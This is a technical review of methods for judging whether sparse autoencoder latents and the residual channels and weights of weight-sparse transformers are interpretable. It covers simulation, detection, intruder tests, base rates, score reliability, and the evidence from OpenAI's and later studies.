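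The main argument for showing top examples is that strong activations affect the model's output most. Bricken and colleagues had a good case for this in their one-layer transformer, where a latent's effect on the output scores is roughly proportional to its activation, but they acknowledged that there is no conclusive argument for deeper models. Weak activations may also be mostly interference from other concepts, in which case leaving them out makes the display clearer.

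Even if a latent's effect is proportional to its activation, its weak activations can matter more in total than its strong ones. If a latent has 20 activations of 10 and 980 activations of 1, the weak ones account for 83 percent of the sum. For the Arabic latent, however, Bricken and colleagues weighted each token by its activation and found that most of the total came from Arabic script, so an explanation based on the top examples describes most of what that latent does.

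Top examples are more informative for SAE latents than for most other units. Oikarinen and colleagues generally argue against relying on top examples, but accept that they may describe SAE latents better than they describe ordinary neurons, because latents are more monosemantic. There is less reason to expect this of a raw channel, which has no threshold to remove weak activity and may carry a different concept at each end of its range.

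## Deciding whether a feature is interpretable

Once a judge has the passages for a unit, a study needs a rule for deciding whether the unit is interpretable. The same latent can pass one test and fail another, so a percentage of interpretable units means little unless the study also states which test it used.

### Specificity and sensitivity

Most tests start from an explanation of what a unit responds to, such as "Arabic script". The unit may fire where the concept is absent, which lowers the explanation's specificity, the share of the unit's activations where the concept is present. It may also fail to fire where the concept is present, which lowers sensitivity, the share of the concept's occurrences where the unit fires.

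$$\text{specificity} = P(\text{concept} \mid \text{active}) \qquad \text{sensitivity} = P(\text{active} \mid \text{concept})$$

Papers that treat the explanation as a prediction of where the unit fires call the first quantity recall and the second precision.

*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) gives the example of a neuron that fires only on pets. The test set has six pictures: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. Intersection over union (IoU) measures how closely a concept matches the neuron's firing. It is the number of pictures where the neuron fires and the concept is present, divided by the number where at least one of these is true.

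| Explanation | Specificity | Sensitivity | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 67% | 100% | 0.67 |
| cat | 33% | 100% | 0.33 |
| pet | 100% | 100% | 1 |
| animal | 100% | 50% | 0.5 |

If a feature fires on all pets and nothing else, the overly broad explanation "animal" would still pass a test of specificity, and the overly narrow "dog" would still pass a test of sensitivity. Perhaps the most common test is to show people a feature's top examples and ask whether an explanation fits them, which measures only specificity.

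### Rating passages against a rubric

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton and colleagues had the language model Claude 3 Opus read passages with the activating text highlighted and rate how well the explanation matched. The model used a rubric, which is a scale with a written meaning for each score.

| Score | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 0 | The concept has nothing to do with the passage |
| 1 | It relates to the passage, but only vaguely or not near the highlighted text |
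| 2 | It relates loosely to the highlighted text, or to the text close by |
| 3 | It cleanly identifies the highlighted text |

The model rated about 1,000 activations for each of the four latents presented at the start of the paper, and the researchers checked some of the ratings by hand. Weak activations got lower ratings, but the rubric doesn't distinguish between the possible causes. The Golden Gate Bridge latent seemed to fire weakly on other San Francisco landmarks, which may be part of what it represents. The explanation could also be slightly wrong, or the latent could be picking up interference.

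The rubric measures specificity but not sensitivity, because the judge sees only text on which the latent fired. A study also needs a rule for combining the ratings. Suppose the passages for one latent score 3, 3, 3, 1 and 0, and those for another all score 2. Both average 2, but if the rule is that most passages must score 3, only the first latent counts as interpretable.

### Simulation

Cunningham and colleagues compared channels, directions and latents using a test called simulation. One language model writes an explanation of a unit, a second uses it to predict the unit's activation at every token of new passages, and the score is the correlation between predicted and true activations. *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023), by Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI, introduced the test and applied it to all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL. OpenAI reported that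 just over 1,000 explanations, about 0.3 percent, scored at least 0.8, and that the vast majority scored poorly.

The result depends heavily on which passages are used for the test. Bau Lab's *Automated Interpretability* points out that neurons fire rarely, so a few random passages may contain almost no activity to predict. The usual solution is top-and-random scoring, used by Cunningham and colleagues, which mixes random passages with those that activate the feature most strongly. This keeps the number of passages manageable but gives the strongest activations far more weight than they have in ordinary text.

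Scoring top and random passages together can inflate the score of a residual channel that stays high through whole passages. Suppose a channel takes the values 10, 6, 9 and 7 on the four tokens of a top passage, and 2, 0, 1 and 1 on a random one. The explanation is "text about numbers", so the simulator predicts 10 for every token of the first passage and 0 for every token of the second. The correlation across both passages is 0.94, although the explanation doesn't predict any of the variation within either one. Reporting separate scores for the top and random passages would help expose this.

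Simulation also tends to favour broad explanations. EleutherAI gives the example of a unit that fires on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The explanation "the word *stop*" covers every activation but predicts many that don't occur, while "*stop* after *don't*" makes correct predictions but misses half the pattern. If the test passages contain few other uses of "stop", the first explanation's false predictions barely lower its score. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) audited the GPT-2 XL explanations and found high error rates even among those with the highest confidence.

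### Detection and fuzzing

Two tests that are cheaper than simulation have a model give yes-or-no answers. In detection, the model reads the explanation and a set of passages and decides which passages activate the latent. In fuzzing, some tokens in each passage are marked, and the model decides whether they are the ones that activate the latent. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* introduced both tests, arguing that a latent is zero on nearly every token, so the task is mostly to predict whether it is active. With an open model as judge and 100 passages per latent, scoring 100,000 latents cost an estimated $588 by detection and $676 by fuzzing, compared with $3,600 for the cheapest form of simulation.

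Detection and fuzzing miss different errors. If a latent fires on the word "the" in legal contracts, the explanation "legal contracts" does well on detection but is little help in fuzzing, because it doesn't identify the word. The explanation "the word *the*" does well on fuzzing but badly on detection, because almost every passage contains "the". Using both tests shows whether an explanation is missing the word or the context.

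Neither test measures what a latent does to the model's output. One latent in Gemma 2 9B makes the model write words associated with reputation, but the text that activates it has no simple pattern, and its detection score was only 0.6. Showing such an effect requires an intervention, such as removing a single weight in a weight-sparse transformer.

### The base-rate problem

Detection tests often use equal numbers of active and inactive examples. If an explanation correctly predicts 90 percent of active tokens and wrongly predicts activity on 10 percent of inactive ones, its accuracy on 100 active and 100 inactive tokens is 90 percent.

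Now suppose the latent fires once in 1,000 tokens. In a million tokens of ordinary text, it fires on 1,000, and the explanation predicts 900 of these. It also predicts activity on 10 percent of the other 999,000 tokens, or 99,900. Only 900 of its 100,800 predictions are real, less than 1 percent. In general, with hit rate $h$, false-alarm rate $f$ and firing rate $p$,

$$\text{share of predictions that are real} = \frac{hp}{hp + f(1-p)}$$

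The table keeps the hit rate at 90 percent.

| Firing rate | 10% false alarms | 0.1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 8% | 90% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.9% | 47% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.09% | 8% |

On a balanced test, accuracy would be 90 percent throughout the first column and about 95 percent throughout the second. Judging whole passages makes the problem milder. If a latent fires on one token in 1,000, independently across tokens, about 3 percent of 32-token passages contain at least one activation. At the original hit and false-alarm rates, now applied to passages, 23 percent of the passages predicted to contain an activation would actually contain one.

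A small test can't measure the false-alarm rate precisely enough for a feature that rarely fires. An explanation with no false alarms on 100 inactive examples could still have a 3 percent false-alarm rate overall. If the feature is active on one example in 1,000, only about 3 percent of the explanation's predictions of activity would be correct. Readers can do this calculation if a paper reports hits, false alarms and the firing rate separately, but not if it reports only a single accuracy figure.

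Some more sophisticated scores have the same weakness. The area under the ROC curve (AUC) is the chance that a judge ranks a random active example above a random inactive one. Suppose a feature is active on one example in 1,000, and its explanation covers all of these plus an equal number of inactive examples. Half of the explanation's positive predictions are wrong, but its AUC is still 0.9995. Oikarinen and colleagues tested 18 measures by deliberately damaging correct concept labels. One check randomly deleted half the labels to make the concept too narrow, and the other added labels to make it too broad. Only five measures passed both checks: correlation, cosine similarity, IoU, the F1 score and the area under the precision–recall curve. AUC failed, and so did correlation when computed with top-and-random sampling.

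### Tests that need no explanation

When few of an explanation's predictions are correct, the explanation, the judge or the latent may be at fault. Judging the latent without an explanation removes the first possibility. It also allows for latents whose pattern people can recognise but can't easily describe.

*Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) uses an intruder test. A judge sees five passages, four that activate the latent and one intruder that doesn't, and has to pick out the intruder. All four active passages come from the same tenth of the latent's activations, ranked by strength, so the test can cover weak activations as well as strong ones. Random guessing would find the intruder 20 percent of the time. On 56 latents from SAEs on MLP outputs in a small open model, SmolLM2 135M, people found it 65 percent of the time overall and 78 percent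 of the time for the strongest activations. They scored above 80 percent on a third of the latents and below 30 percent on one in seven.

In a variation of the intruder test, all five passages activated the latent, but one came from a different tenth by activation strength. If most latents had a single meaning that was either present or absent, a judge should do no better than chance, which is 20 percent. A language model found a weakly activating intruder among the strongest examples 51 percent of the time, so the text changes with the strength of activation.

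The intruder test measures whether a latent's activating passages have something recognisable in common. It doesn't measure sensitivity, which is whether the latent fires on all text of that kind. Templeton and colleagues found sensitivity hard to measure because it requires an unbiased supply of text about the concept. As a basic check, they gave Claude the first sentence of Wikipedia's article on the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages, and the bridge latent was the most active on average each time. Few latents correspond to a subject with its own encyclopedia article, so this check has limited use.

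Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, had a language model write the text instead. Their method has four steps:

1. Collect 15 short activating passages for a latent, ten with the highest activations and five drawn with probability weighted by activation.
2. Give them to GPT-4.1-mini, without any explanation, and ask for ten new texts of the same kind.
3. Run the new texts through the original model and the SAE.
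4. Count the fraction that activate the latent.

In an SAE with about a million latents on the layer 12 residual stream of Gemma 2 2B, most latents scored well on this test, but scores covered the whole range from 0 to 1. Among 1,347 latents that scored at least 0.9 on the usual automated interpretability test, 82 (about 6 percent) fired on at most half of the new texts that seemed to match them, and 23 fired on at most a fifth.

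To check whether the new texts were just poor imitations, human raters compared texts with a latent's real examples without knowing where each text came from. They called 79 percent of the generated texts that had failed to activate the latent "indistinguishable" from the real examples, against 83 percent of texts that did activate it. They judged only one of the 62 failures to be unrelated. This is good evidence that the latents failed to activate on text that people would expect to activate them. A latent might still detect something narrower that people don't notice, but then the obvious explanation of it would be wrong.

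Feature absorption is one known cause of low sensitivity. An SAE may have one latent for mathematics and another for algebra. Because the training objective rewards having few active latents, the mathematics latent can fail to activate on algebra. Someone who reads its activating examples will see only mathematics and may never notice that algebra is missing. Larger dictionaries had lower sensitivity on average, 0.85 to 0.87 with a million latents compared with 0.92 to 0.94 with 65,000.

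These figures cover only 2,061 of the 10,000 latents that the researchers drew from the million-latent SAE. They kept a latent if it had 15 activating examples in two million tokens and at least 90 percent of those examples still activated it after being shortened. This filter removed rare latents and those that depend on distant context, so the average over all live latents could be quite different.

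### How much of a score comes from the latent

Automated scores are useful for comparing latents only if a latent gets a similar score when someone repeats the test with equally reasonable choices. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben and colleagues changed one choice at a time, using four bodies of text, five random draws of examples, two models to write explanations, and three paraphrases of each explanation. They also compared three types of SAE, from layer 8 of Pythia-160M and layer 16 of Apertus-8B. Gemini Flash did all the scoring.

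They measured reliability with the intraclass correlation:

$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\text{variance between latents}}{\text{variance between latents} + \text{variance within latents}}$$

An ICC of 0.15 means that 15 percent of the variation in scores comes from lasting differences between latents, and the rest comes from the same latent scoring differently under different conditions. By convention, an ICC below 0.5 is poor. Estimates can fall slightly below zero when there is no detectable consistency. Each cell gives Pythia first and Apertus second. Purity, the fourth test, checks whether a latent's highest activations fall on passages that a judge says express the concept.

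| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Body of text | 0.03, 0.16 | 0.15, 0.41 | 0.08, 0.02 | 0.12, 0.11 |
| Examples drawn | −0.02, −0.05 | 0.18, 0.07 | 0.35, 0.16 | −0.01, −0.08 |
| Explaining model | 0.57, 0.44 | 0.75, 0.85 | 0.30, 0.13 | 0.48, 0.29 |
| Wording of explanation | 0.86, 0.93 | 0.82, 0.93 | 0.24, 0.27 | 0.65, 0.85 |

Detection was the most reliable test overall, and fuzzing was unreliable even when only the wording changed. Changing the text or the examples made simulation and detection far less reliable than changing the explaining model or its wording did. Results can legitimately depend on the text to some extent, but they should not depend on which examples are randomly drawn.

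A second analysis divided the variance among the five sources:

| Test and model | Text | Examples | Explaining model | Wording | SAE type |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, Pythia | 38% | 50% | 5% | 4% | 2% |
| Detection, Pythia | 60% | 20% | 11% | 8% | 1% |
| Simulation, Apertus | 39% | 47% | 5% | 5% | 3% |
| Detection, Apertus | 46% | 17% | 9% | 13% | 15% |

The type of SAE, which is often what a study wants to compare, never accounted for more than 15 percent. The rows add up to about 100 percent without an entry for the latents, so the percentages compare the sources with one another but don't measure how much of a score is noise. They are also approximate. For simulation on Pythia, the share of the example draw is 59 percent in the paper's main text but 50 percent in its detailed results.

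The results for the example draw need some caution because average simulation scores varied more than expected between draws. On Pythia, the averages for the five draws were 0.21, 0.27, 0.52, 0.08 and −0.12. With 239 latents, independent random draws should produce averages within a few hundredths of each other. Apertus had almost the same sequence, with 0.15, 0.21, 0.46, 0.09 and −0.13. Something common to all latents, perhaps a shared random seed or the choice of test passages, probably shifted the scores within each draw together. These shifts count as variance within latents and lower the ICC.

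Shifts that affect all latents equally don't explain all of the variation, because they would leave the ranking of latents unchanged, and the rankings were unstable too. The ten latents with the highest simulation scores in one draw overlapped with the top ten in another about as much as two random sets of ten would. Scores could also differ when the explanations were similar. For one Pythia latent, all five draws led to nearly identical explanations about algebraic equations, but the simulation score ranged from −0.18 to 0.73, while the detection score was 0.65 every time.

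The choice of text also determined which latents the team could score. Of 300 latents drawn from the Pythia SAE, 258 had at least one activating example in the Pile, 215 had one in Wikipedia, and 190 had one in all four bodies of text. In each of the four, 121 had ten examples. For Apertus, the team had to draw 2,000 latents to find 264 that were active enough in any of the four. Each body of text had only 320,000 tokens, so latents that rarely activate were easy to miss. A study on Wikipedia and a study on the Pile would therefore report percentages for different groups of latents, even if both started from the same random draw.

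### Agreement between people and models

How well automated scores match human judgement depends on the scoring task. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* asked people to rate explanations on a four-point scale, from unrelated to the text to an accurate description of the active tokens. Across 81 latents and 700 passages, the rank correlation with the human ratings was 0.69 for fuzzing, 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection. Fuzzing did best here but had poor reliability in the later study, which used different models, SAEs and judges.

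Agreement was closer on the intruder test, where people and models did the same task. Paulo and Belrose found a rank correlation of 0.85 between human accuracy and that of Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 56 latents. In a smaller comparison of 40 latents, two people's scores correlated at 0.87 with each other, and at 0.86 and 0.69 with the model's. The human raters were the researchers, and in the smaller comparison they saw only three to five sets of passages per latent. The choice of judge also matters, since Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model, found the intruder only 27 percent of the time.

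A high correlation means that people and models rank latents in much the same order, but they can still disagree about how many are interpretable. On the intruder test, people mostly scored latents higher than Claude did, so more latents would pass a fixed cutoff with human judges than with Claude.

### Comparing percentages between papers

When a study applies a cutoff, small changes in scoring can have large effects on the share of latents it counts as interpretable. Across the four bodies of text, the Pythia SAE's average simulation score ranged from 0.567 on computer code to 0.705 on the Pile. If scores were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.3, a study that counted latents above 0.6 as interpretable would report 46 percent on code and 64 percent on the Pile. Two papers that reported these figures might seem to describe SAEs of very different quality.

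Random errors in individual scores also distort the share of latents above a cutoff, though they largely cancel out in an average over many latents. If every latent has a true score of 0.65 and the test adds random errors with a standard deviation of 0.1, 31 percent of latents will score above 0.7. Averaging five independent scores for each latent would lower this to 13 percent.

Comparisons are safer when one team scores both sets of units with the same text, rule for choosing examples, models and cutoff. Even then, which set scores higher can depend on the test. On Pythia, a standard ReLU SAE scored 0.76 on simulation, against 0.60 for a Matryoshka SAE (a design with nested groups of latents), but 0.66 against 0.68 on detection. Van der Ben and colleagues recommend that papers report the body of text, the number of examples and how they were chosen, the number of draws, the explaining model,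 and at least one measure of stability. Their list omits the judge model and the cutoff, which papers should also report.

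## Random residual channels in weight-sparse transformers

In a study that OpenAI published in November 2025, Gao and colleagues remarked that randomly selected nodes seem "somewhat interpretable". These nodes were single neurons and channels, read directly without a sparse autoencoder. They trained their transformers in a way that makes single channels more likely than usual to be interpretable. There is little evidence for this remark, but a later study tested random parts of one of these models on a much larger scale.

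### How the models work

The models are small GPT-2-style transformers trained only on Python code. Most have eight layers and 2,048 residual channels, and they process up to 256 tokens at a time. Two OpenAI language models generated the training data, which consists of 10 billion tokens of deliberately simple, repetitive programs and 25 billion tokens closer to ordinary Python.

Training starts with all weights nonzero and steadily reduces the nonzero share over the first half of the run. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero at the end. The embedding and biases are also made sparse. The main exception is a dense table that scores every possible next token from the current token alone, so the sparse weights don't have to store common pairs of tokens.

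The models also limit activations. Whenever a block reads from or writes to the stream, the model keeps the quarter of values largest in absolute size and sets the rest to zero. A block in a model with 2,048 channels therefore reads at most 512 nonzero values at each token. The model doesn't apply this step to the running sum, so a channel can hold a small nonzero value that the next block reads as zero.

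These models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of similar ability. But their circuits for the 20 Python tasks were on average about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model that predicted code equally well.

### Why single channels are a sensible pool

Almost any rotation of the residual stream would make a weight-sparse model's zero weights nonzero, so the model depends on its particular axes. The limit on nonzero weights also favors keeping each concept on one channel. Suppose a concept lies along the direction (0.6, 0.8), which uses two channels. A neuron that writes the concept to the stream needs two output weights, and a neuron that reads it cleanly needs two input weights. If the concept lies along one channel, each neuron needs only one weight, leaving two for use elsewhere in the model. *The difference between activation sparsity, circuit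 sparsity, and weight sparsity*, a post on the same line of work, likewise treats the neurons and residual channels of such a model as its features. *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (Yan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) also uses the model's own channels as the units when comparing weight-sparse training with other methods.

Gao and colleagues chose RMSNorm over LayerNorm because RMSNorm keeps a zero channel at zero. They also found that the kurtosis of the residual stream rose as they made the weights sparser, which fits with a few channels being active per token.

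Weight-sparse transformers may still have superposition. Gao and colleagues report that concepts are often spread over several nodes that also do other work, especially in the circuits for harder tasks, though much less than in dense models. This may be because the models are too narrow. They have thousands of channels, whereas large SAEs have millions of latents, so a model with more than a few thousand concepts may have to use the same channel to represent several of them.

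The pool also depends on whether a researcher samples channels or nodes. An eight-layer model has 16 attention and MLP blocks, and each can read from and write to a channel, so one channel can have up to 32 nodes. Some of these nodes carry nearly the same information. In one model, the attention blocks in layers 2 and 3 both write to channel 1249, which records how deeply the current token is nested inside lists, and their activations are highly correlated. A researcher who samples nodes at random could draw both and count one concept twice.

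### Four random nodes

The published evidence for the description "somewhat interpretable" is a screenshot of four nodes from one model. The team picked them at random after pruning away dead nodes. All four are reads, meaning the value of one channel after normalisation, as a particular block receives it. For each node, the screenshot shows the 5th and 95th percentile values and three passages of code.

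| Node | Near the 5th percentile | Near the 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 2 MLP, channel 575 | −2.72: a graph search, a sprinkler schedule and a comment about a loop | 5.04: numerical data, such as a list of numbers in scientific notation |
| Layer 1 MLP, channel 156 | −0.75: code that works through the nodes of a graph or tree | 0: no clear pattern |
| Layer 1 MLP, channel 467 | 0: no clear pattern | 1.39: new function definitions, some in programs about graphs |
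| Layer 1 attention, channel 713 | −0.08: no clear pattern | 1.18: checks that a coordinate is within bounds |

The high end of channel 713 has the clearest pattern. Its three passages come from two maze programs and a geometry program, and all contain a test of the form `0 <= x < limit`. The low end of channel 156 is also fairly clear, with loops over child nodes, successor nodes and a queue of nodes still to visit. The high ends of channels 575 and 467 have looser themes. One of these, function definitions, is weak because most Python programs contain many of them. The other four ends show no obvious pattern. "Somewhat interpretable" is a reasonable description of these channels, but another reader might judge several of the eight ends differently.

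Two of the eight percentile values are exactly zero, the 95th for channel 156 and the 5th for channel 467. The high examples for channel 156 and the low examples for channel 467 are therefore passages on which the channel's value was zero. A table of scores and a piece of path-finding code appear in both sets.

The zeros also show that each of these nodes is mostly one-sided. Channel 156 is negative on at least 5 percent of tokens but positive on no more than 5 percent, and channel 467 is the reverse. The low end of channel 713 may not mean much either, since −0.08 is so small next to 1.18. A display with one end blank doesn't mean that a node like these is bad.

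The display puts nodes that fire on fewer than 5 percent of tokens at a greater disadvantage, because both of their percentiles are zero. SAE latents usually fire on fewer than 4 percent of tokens, so the nodes most like good latents would look the worst.

The passages shown are those nearest each percentile, so the strongest activations are missing. The caption describes them as random documents from the top and bottom 5 percent, but the activations printed beside them differ from the percentile values by less than 0.0001. Passages with the strongest activations might have looked cleaner or revealed a different theme.

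Gao and colleagues report no interpretability rate, independent rater or control. Four nodes would be too few to estimate the rate usefully anyway. If two of the four are interpretable, the 95 percent Wilson interval runs from 15 to 85 percent, and if all four are, its lower bound is still 51 percent.

A control is very important here because the training data is so repetitive. Graph searches, mazes and path-finding appear throughout the screenshot, even in the passages where channels 156 and 467 are zero, so three passages chosen at random might well share a theme. The obvious controls would be random passages, and random channels from a dense model trained on the same code, all displayed in the same way to a rater who didn't know which was which.

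All four nodes come from layers 1 and 2, which is slightly odd for a random draw. If every layer of an eight-layer model had an equal chance, four random nodes would fall within two neighbouring layers only about 3 percent of the time, compared with about 18 percent in a four-layer model, which the team also trained. Pruning may also have left more nodes in some layers than in others. The paper doesn't specify the model or how many nodes survived, so readers can't tell which part of the network the sample represents.

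The models probably represent simple concepts, according to the caption, whether they have four layers or eight. Random channels in a model trained on varied English text could be harder to interpret, even if weight sparsity worked equally well in that model.

Other researchers can now draw a larger sample. *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, 2026) announced automatic labels for every MLP neuron and every residual channel at each layer of OpenAI's Python model. The displays show the highest and lowest activations side by side, and a language model labels the two ends separately. For one neuron, the positive end is the keyword `for` and the negative end is the built-in function `sorted`. Neuronpedia's *circuitgpt-python* (2026) pages include a button that opens a random feature.

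The labels don't yet show what fraction of random channels are interpretable. Existing labelling tools produced descriptions like "snippets of code", which fit every passage in the corpus, so Lin and colleagues wrote a tool for Python that gives more specific labels. But a language model will write a label for almost anything, and they warn that the work is not fully validated. They also simplified the sample code to remove words the model had never learned, which made the displays easier to interpret. This is sensible for a model trained on simple programs, but a study of random channels should report it because it changes the text used to judge the channels.

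### A node chosen for its clarity

Gao and colleagues also show a node that they label as cherry-picked, the layer 10 attention block's write to channel 83. It is part of the circuit that determines whether a string should end with a single or a double quotation mark. The node is positive inside double-quoted strings, negative inside single-quoted strings and close to zero outside strings.

This display is much more thorough than the one for the random nodes. It has passages from the top and bottom 0.1, 1, 10 and 50 percent of activations across the whole pretraining data, not just the task, and the pattern holds throughout. A reader who saw only the positive end would call the node a detector of double-quoted strings and miss what it does at the negative end.

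The quote node shows that a residual write in one of these models can have a clear meaning, both in what activates it and in its downstream effect, but it doesn't show how common such nodes are. The paper's other named channels, such as the one for nesting depth, also came from circuits for particular tasks.

Another difficulty in rating random channels is that a channel's value can matter, not just whether it is active. The nesting-depth channel takes different values outside a list, inside a list and inside a list within a list, so "fires inside lists" would be a correct but incomplete explanation. Gao and colleagues tested this more generally by replacing every node in a circuit with a switch that had only two values. The circuits still worked for some tasks but not for others, so an explanation of when a node is active can leave out part of what the model uses.

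### Nodes that change meaning after pruning

Nodes from task circuits may also be misleading examples because the circuits may not reflect how the full model works. In *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, Drori (2026) trained two-layer weight-sparse models on simple English stories and applied much the same pruning method. The main results mostly held up, with sparse models usually having smaller circuits than a dense one and the circuits looking interpretable. But several circuits did not match what the full model was doing.

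Two of the clearest cases are writes to residual channels. In the pruned model, a write to channel 244 tracked whether the first person named in a sentence was male or female, and it helped the model choose between "him" and "her". In the full model, its value at the end of the sentence didn't depend on that person's name. A write to channel 1455 separated questions from statements in the pruned model but not in the full one. Someone who labelled these channels from the pruned circuit would have given them explanations that were clear but wrong for the full model.

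Pruning also found a circuit for a nonsensical task. Drori changed a pronoun task so that the right next word was "is" after a male name and "when" after a female name. A small circuit of about 30 nodes got more than 95 percent of these right. The real pronoun task needed about ten nodes, so the nonsensical version was harder.

One cause may be the final normalisation step. Freezing most nodes shortens the stream vector, and normalisation then scales up the remaining contributions in proportion. When Drori held the scaling at its original values, the circuits became much larger. A commenter on the post proposed a more general cause, which is that with thousands of nodes to freeze, an optimiser can find combinations whose effects cancel to produce the right answer. The commenter recommended letting an adversary choose which of the unneeded nodes to freeze, so that a circuit has to work whatever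 the other nodes are doing.

Different pruning runs also produced different circuits. Drori pruned one model 100 times for a task in which "him" or "her" had to match the first of two names. In the training prompts, the two people always had opposite genders, so a circuit could succeed by choosing the pronoun that didn't match the second name. Many of the 77 runs that reached the target loss produced circuits that used this shortcut. The full model can't have relied on it, because it was right 81 percent of the time when both people had the same gender.

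There are good replies to part of this. Drori froze nodes at zero, whereas Gao and colleagues froze them at their average. Drori accepts that averages might have given more faithful circuits, though with about 100 more nodes for the simple pronoun task. Another commenter was surprised that zeros gave smaller circuits, having generally found the opposite, but found the changes in node behaviour convincing. Gao and colleagues had also run the reverse check, freezing only a circuit's nodes and leaving the rest of the model intact, and performance on the task fell sharply. That is good evidence that the nodes matter in the full model, but they could still play a different part there than in the isolated circuit.

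Drori concludes that the pruning method is flawed and that the results provide little evidence about weight-sparse training itself. They provide even less evidence against interpreting random nodes, since a researcher can examine those in the full model without finding a circuit first. The interpretation of the quote node is also better supported than those of channels 244 and 1455, because its pattern held across ordinary code.

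For each task, Drori ranked nodes by how much the loss rose when each was removed. The circuits contained few of the top 20, and the top nodes they left out often had dense activations with no apparent meaning. Drori suspects that these nodes act like a constant that keeps activations in their normal range. That can't be the whole explanation, because the result was the same when Drori froze nodes at their averages instead of removing them, and freezing a constant at its average changes nothing. A sample weighted by effect on the loss might therefore seem considerably less interpretable than a uniform sample.

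### Random weights, tested at scale

The closest thing to a proper random sample from these models concerns single weights. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim, in *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable* (2026), drew random nonzero weights and asked whether a short rule could predict when each one matters. They did this in five steps:

1. Set the weight to zero, run the model over a body of text, and record how much its predictions change at each token.
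2. Show a language model the places where they changed most. It writes up to 100 candidate rules, each a short Python function that looks at a token and its neighbours and returns true or false.
3. Keep the weight at zero except where the rule is true. The share of the lost performance that returns is the *recovery*.
4. Do the opposite, restoring the weight only where the rule is false. The share that returns is the *inverse*.
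5. Choose the best rule and test it on new text.

If $L_0$ is the model's normal loss, $L_{\text{zero}}$ the loss without the weight, and $L_f$ and $L_{\text{not }f}$ the losses in steps 3 and 4, then

$$r = 1 - \frac{L_f - L_0}{L_{\text{zero}} - L_0} \qquad v = 1 - \frac{L_{\text{not }f} - L_0}{L_{\text{zero}} - L_0}$$

and the score is the smaller of $r$ and $1 - v$. A weight counts as interpretable if the recovery is at least 0.75, the inverse is at most 0.25, and the rule is true on no more than half of all tokens.

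Suppose that removing a weight raises the loss from 2.3400 to 2.3410. Restoring the weight only on tokens where the rule is true lowers the loss to 2.3401, so the recovery is 0.9. Restoring it only on the other tokens lowers the loss to 2.3409, so the inverse is 0.1 and the score is 0.9. A rule that picked 40 percent of tokens at random would have a recovery of about 0.4, an inverse of about 0.6 and a score of about 0.4. Because no rule may cover more than half the tokens, the chance baseline is at most about 0.5 on average.

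Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim applied the test to OpenAI's Python model, to a sparse and a dense model from Drori's work, and to Pythia-70M. The in-sample rate is measured on the same text the language model used to write the rules. The robust rate is measured on ten separate slices of new text. To count toward the robust rate, a weight has to pass the threshold and score reliably above a baseline for uninterpretable weights.

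| Model | In-sample rate | Robust rate | Robust as a share of in-sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's sparse Python model | 37.3% | 15.0% | 40% |
| Drori's sparse model | 21.4% | 9.6% | 45% |
| Drori's dense model | 13.2% | 1.5% | 11% |
| Pythia-70M (dense) | 12.0% | 0.4% | 3% |

The comparison between Drori's two models is the most useful because both learned from the same stories. The sparse model's rate is only 1.6 times the dense model's on the original text, but 6.4 times as high under the robust test. Much of the dense models' apparent interpretability came from choosing the best of up to 100 rules using the same text that had suggested the rules. A reader who saw only the results on the original text might have concluded that about one weight in eight in an ordinary transformer has a simple explanation.

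The sparse models' scores were also much more stable across different slices of text. Lasting differences between weights accounted for 85 to 90 percent of the variation in their scores, compared with 47 percent in Pythia-70M.

The study's abstracts give other percentages. The conference abstract gives 17 to 35 percent for sparse models and 5 to 9 percent for dense ones, the rates after a single check on new text. Another version gives 12 to 31 percent for sparse models. The robust rates are lower because they require more evidence for each weight. The percentages also depend on which language model writes the rules. Switching among four language models changed the rates by up to about 30 percentage points, with stronger models finding more interpretable weights. The four transformers ranked in the same order each time, so the comparison between them is much more reliable than any single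 percentage.

The rates may also be too low, because the rules can express only simple conditions. Most of them check a single token, such as whether it is the keyword `import` or `from`. One weight in the quotation-mark circuit scored −0.98 when rules could check only the current token, since a quotation mark looks the same whether it opens or closes a string. It scored 0.83 when rules could also check up to eight earlier tokens. A weight that depended on something 50 tokens earlier, or on whether a phrase referred to a person, would still fail.

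All these figures rightly exclude the zero weights. If one weight in 1,000 is nonzero, counting every zero as interpretable would give a rate of 99.915 percent when 15 percent of the nonzero weights are interpretable, and 99.9 percent when none are.

### From weights to channels

The 15 percent figure is for weights, not residual channels. A weight connects a channel to one neuron or attention channel, and the test shows when that connection matters. A residual channel can have many connections, and each could follow a simple rule even if the channel as a whole responded to several unrelated things.

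A neuron can also look simpler from its activations than from its weights. One neuron in Drori's sparse model is high on verbs of speech such as "announced" and "whispered", and low on "is" and "are". It has 86 nonzero input weights, and the 20 with the largest effects fall into five groups. Some raise it on verbs of speech, some lower it on verbs of thought such as "believed", and others respond to punctuation, to "would" and "could", or to a few specific words. Some of these weights fail the test individually, including the one for "would" and "could". A rater who read only the neuron's top examples would probably pass it, but a test of its weights would give a mixed result.

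The weight study makes it more plausible that random residual channels are easier to interpret in sparse models than in dense ones. The channels get their values through the same weights, and the sparse models did much better on the study's test, which used a threshold, new text and dense controls. But the size of the advantage for channels is unknown, and the screenshot of four nodes isn't enough to estimate it.

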